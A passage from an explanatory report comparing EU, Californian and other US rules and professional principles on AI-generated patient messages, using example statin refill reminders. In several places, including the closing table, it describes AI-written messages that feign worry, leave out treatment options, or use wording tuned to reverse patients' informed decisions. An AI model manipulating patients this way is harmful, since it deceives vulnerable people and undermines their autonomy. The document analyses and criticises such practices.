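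A separate rule requires a clinic that uses emotion recognition to tell the people affected, whether the software works during a call or analyses the recording later. The clinic doesn't have to explain the purpose, so "This call uses emotion recognition" could be enough, even if the clinic is looking for the moment when a patient is easiest to sway.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's voice. This definition covers a phone system that detects fear in a shaking voice, but generally not a system that detects it in the typed sentence "I'm scared of the anaesthetic". Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* notes that the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and bans it in workplaces and education.

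### California's rule on AI-written clinical messages

California's disclosure law for clinics, AB 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025 (ArentFox Schiff, *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with instructions for reaching a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email, stay displayed throughout an online chat, and be spoken at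 the start and end of a phone call.

Insurers, retail pharmacies and drug companies are not on the list, so an insurer seeking better star ratings could apparently send a patient the same message without the disclaimer. Messages about scheduling and billing are also exempt, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). A simple refill reminder is a borderline case, because ordering tablets is an administrative task but the drug's name reveals something about the patient's health.

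LexBlog notes that AB 3030 doesn't directly regulate the content of a message. A clinic can therefore send "I've been worried about you" with a disclaimer at the top, although the disclaimer makes the patient less likely to believe the message. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has prohibited AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Calling a chatbot "Nurse Amy" would be risky under that law, but having it say "I" without giving a name probably wouldn't be.

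#### The exception for messages a clinician has reviewed

A clinic doesn't need the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This exception makes sense because it gives clinics more reason to pay for review, which catches mistakes such as the follow-up recommendations that AI added to urologists' replies in Luo and colleagues' study.

But the exception allows AI-written sympathy to go undisclosed. A clinician can check a claim about muscle pain against the patient's record or the medical literature, but "I was so sorry to hear about your legs" is true only if the sender was sorry, and a reviewer can't make it true by approving it.

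The law doesn't set a minimum time for review, so a few seconds of review by a clinician may be enough to qualify for the exception. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be the person who signs the message. A nurse who has never met the patient could approve a draft that goes out under Dr Lee's name with no mention of AI. Clinics have a strong reason to use the exception, because Ruben and colleagues found that AI-written text seems most caring under a physician's name.

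California could close most of this gap without labelling every reviewed message by limiting the exception to messages reviewed by the person who signs them, and still requiring the disclaimer when a message reports a feeling that the signer didn't put there. Dr Lee could then use AI to tidy up her own condolences without a disclaimer, but would need one if the AI added condolences she had never thought of. Regulators could easily check the clinic's records to see who reviewed a message, but the rule about feelings would be difficult to enforce because only Dr Lee knows what she felt.

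### State bans on AI therapy

Several American states limit AI in mental health care. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, compares the laws as they stood on 25 October 2026. The table shows four of them.

| State | What it restricts or requires | Highest penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 |
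| Nevada | No AI that claims to be a therapist, counsellor or doctor, or that someone "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | $15,000 |
| Tennessee | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their operators may not sell users' health information | $2,500 |

Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws in June 2026 that, like the Illinois law, require a licensed professional to provide therapy. Moen lists Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont as the states that prohibit AI therapy. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) adds Tennessee, Colorado and Maine. The counts differ partly because Moen doesn't treat Tennessee's advertising rule as a ban, and partly because he or she includes only laws available in an official text. Maine enacted a health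 AI law in April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

A motivational interviewing (MI) chatbot for smokers, like Toronto's MIBot, might fall under some of these laws. Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Psychiatrists classify tobacco use disorder as a mental disorder, so a regulator could argue that a chatbot that helps people quit provides treatment.

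The chatbot's developers could argue that nurses and smoking helpline staff use motivational interviewing without being therapists, and that Illinois exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. This is a reasonable defence, but the exemption fits a leaflet better than a chatbot that discusses one person's ambivalence for 20 minutes. In Illinois, a cautious developer would have a licensed professional provide the service.

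Nevada's test is whether a person doing the same job would be practising professional mental health care. A volunteer on a smoking helpline probably isn't, so a chatbot doing the same work should be acceptable. But Ali and colleagues call MIBot a "counsellor" in the title of their article, and Nevada prohibits AI providers from calling their systems that. A developer there would need to change the description even if the conversations stayed the same.

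A chatbot that used the same MI techniques to discuss statins would almost certainly fall outside these laws, because high cholesterol isn't a mental health problem. A chatbot encouraging people with psychosis to keep taking antipsychotic drugs would be much closer to therapy. Because these laws apply based on the kind of health problem, they don't protect statin patients from selective reflection.

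The Illinois law is unusual because it mentions empathy. It counts reassurance or empathy in response to emotional distress as therapeutic communication, which therapists may not leave to AI. It also bars them from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states". This second ban conflicts with ethicists' advice that hospitals let language models detect distress and leave the comforting to people. The law applies to therapy, so a psychotherapy practice in Illinois couldn't follow that advice, though a surgical ward could.

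### Companion chatbots and pending bills

A larger group of state laws covers companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in September that laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect and that nine more states' laws would start in 2027. Common requirements include disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis and not passing the chatbot off as a licensed professional.

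Most clinic chatbots probably don't count as companion chatbots. California's law, for instance, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. A coaching bot that chats with a patient every few days about diet, sleep and family could be harder to classify, particularly if it remembers personal details from earlier chats.

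More laws are likely. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states. A later update from the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Only five states enacted chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). When Gluck and Fryc compiled their list, one bill had passed a chamber of Congress and two had passed committees. Moen still found no federal law in late October.

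Some of the provisions that Gluck and Fryc track bear directly on warm messages, including limits on systems that encourage emotional attachment or simulate loneliness or distress. They also classify Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, as addressing sycophancy. If lawmakers extended such limits to clinics, messages like "I've been worried about you" would be among the first to come under scrutiny.

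### Older American rules on data, deception and calls

The federal rules that apply most directly to refill messages predate language models. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires clinics, pharmacies and insurers to get a patient's written authorisation before using their health information for marketing. A message that encourages someone to buy or use a product is normally marketing, but a clinic's messages about a patient's own treatment are exempt if the product's maker isn't paying for them.

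A second exception allows a drug's maker to pay for refill reminders to patients currently prescribed the drug, provided the payment is reasonably related to the cost of sending them. The federal health department says the exception also covers encouragement to take the drug as directed, and reminders about prescriptions that lapsed within the past 90 days. If a message costs five cents to send, a drug company could pay a pharmacy about five cents to send it to the statin patient, who is two months late for a refill. The pharmacy would need the patient's written authorisation if the company paid $2 for each refill, or if the patient were four months late.

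This limits drug companies' influence but doesn't affect an insurer that wants a Medicare bonus, because the drug's maker doesn't pay the bonus. The rule also doesn't cover tone or completeness, so messages B and C both qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately requires a company that advertises the benefits of its own prescription drug to present the risks too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect their choice. If a business targets a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

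Message C makes a false claim of worry and seriously misleads by omitting the muscle pain and the other options. The omission is probably the stronger basis for a complaint, because a patient deciding whether to restart would want to know that other treatments exist. A company could defend the claim of worry by citing trials in which empathic wording hardly affected behaviour, but this defence would be awkward for a company that had paid for the wording. The FTC generally has no power over non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals, and it mostly leaves insurance to the states. State consumer laws may fill some of these gaps.

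The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to have a person's prior consent before calling them with an artificial voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The FCC has treated patients who give a clinic their phone number as having consented to calls about their care.

It also lets health providers make some calls to mobile phones without consent, including prescription notifications. These calls must be free to the patient, last no more than a minute, and come no more than once a day and three times a week. An agent like Linda, which asks about the patient's grandchildren before discussing medicines, would soon reach the one-minute limit. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, however, trial courts have not had to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

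A person can sue for $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. This gives patients some protection from persistent calls, which the AI laws barely address. Patients have less protection from text messages, because the rule on artificial voices doesn't cover texts and courts have narrowed the rule on automatic dialling. A clinic faces fewer restrictions if it texts message C than if it has a synthetic voice read the message over the phone.

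Whether medical device rules apply depends on what the software is for. The FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce them against low-risk software that coaches patients or prompts them to take their medicines on schedule. A chatbot that judged the patient's aching harmless and recommended restarting the medicine would be assessing a symptom, so the FDA would be more likely to treat it as a device. In the EU, the Commission notes that systems inferring emotions for medical diagnosis or treatment may also have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

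### What professional bodies ask

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted principles on AI in 2023. Under them, doctors and patients should be told when AI directly affects care or medical decisions, and AI shouldn't create messages on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. California's AB 3030 doesn't require disclosure if any licensed provider has reviewed the message, whereas the AMA asks for review by the physician in whose name the message goes out and doesn't treat that review as a substitute for telling patients. Morgan Lewis nevertheless describes AB 3030 as consistent with the AMA's recommendations.

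In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) put protecting autonomy first among its six principles for AI in health. Its 2024 guidance on large generative models lists manipulation as a risk when patients use them directly. Neither the WHO nor the American Medical Association can fine a clinic, so their principles matter mainly because employers and purchasers can write them into contracts, and because the principles apply to influence that causes no measurable injury.

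### The four messages under the rules

The table applies the EU's AI Act and California's AB 3030 to the example messages.

| Message | EU AI Act | California's AB 3030 | Left to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain reminder | Lawful, with no duty to disclose a fixed reminder | No disclaimer if it is a standard template | It ignores what the patient told the nurse |
| B, warm and accurate | Lawful persuasion, with disclosure if an AI holds the conversation | Disclaimer unless a clinician reviewed it | It doesn't give the size of the benefit |
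| C, warm and incomplete | Possibly deceptive, but banned only if serious harm is likely, with the same disclosure duty as B | Same as B | False worry, missing options and a sense of obligation |
| D, tuned on refills | Nobody has to intend manipulation, but serious harm must still be likely | Disclaimer and a way to reach a human, since no clinician reviews it | Choosing words because they work, and reversing informed decisions |

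California law treats B and C alike, even though B helps the patient decide and C interferes with the decision. The EU's ban distinguishes between them in principle, but only when serious harm to the patient is likely. For a clinic sending statin messages, European consumer law and the FTC's rule on deception are probably greater risks, because neither requires an injury to health.

These rules give Helen little protection. The clinic that sends message D could comply with AB 3030 by adding a disclaimer and a phone number, and keep choosing whichever sentence persuades the most patients like her.
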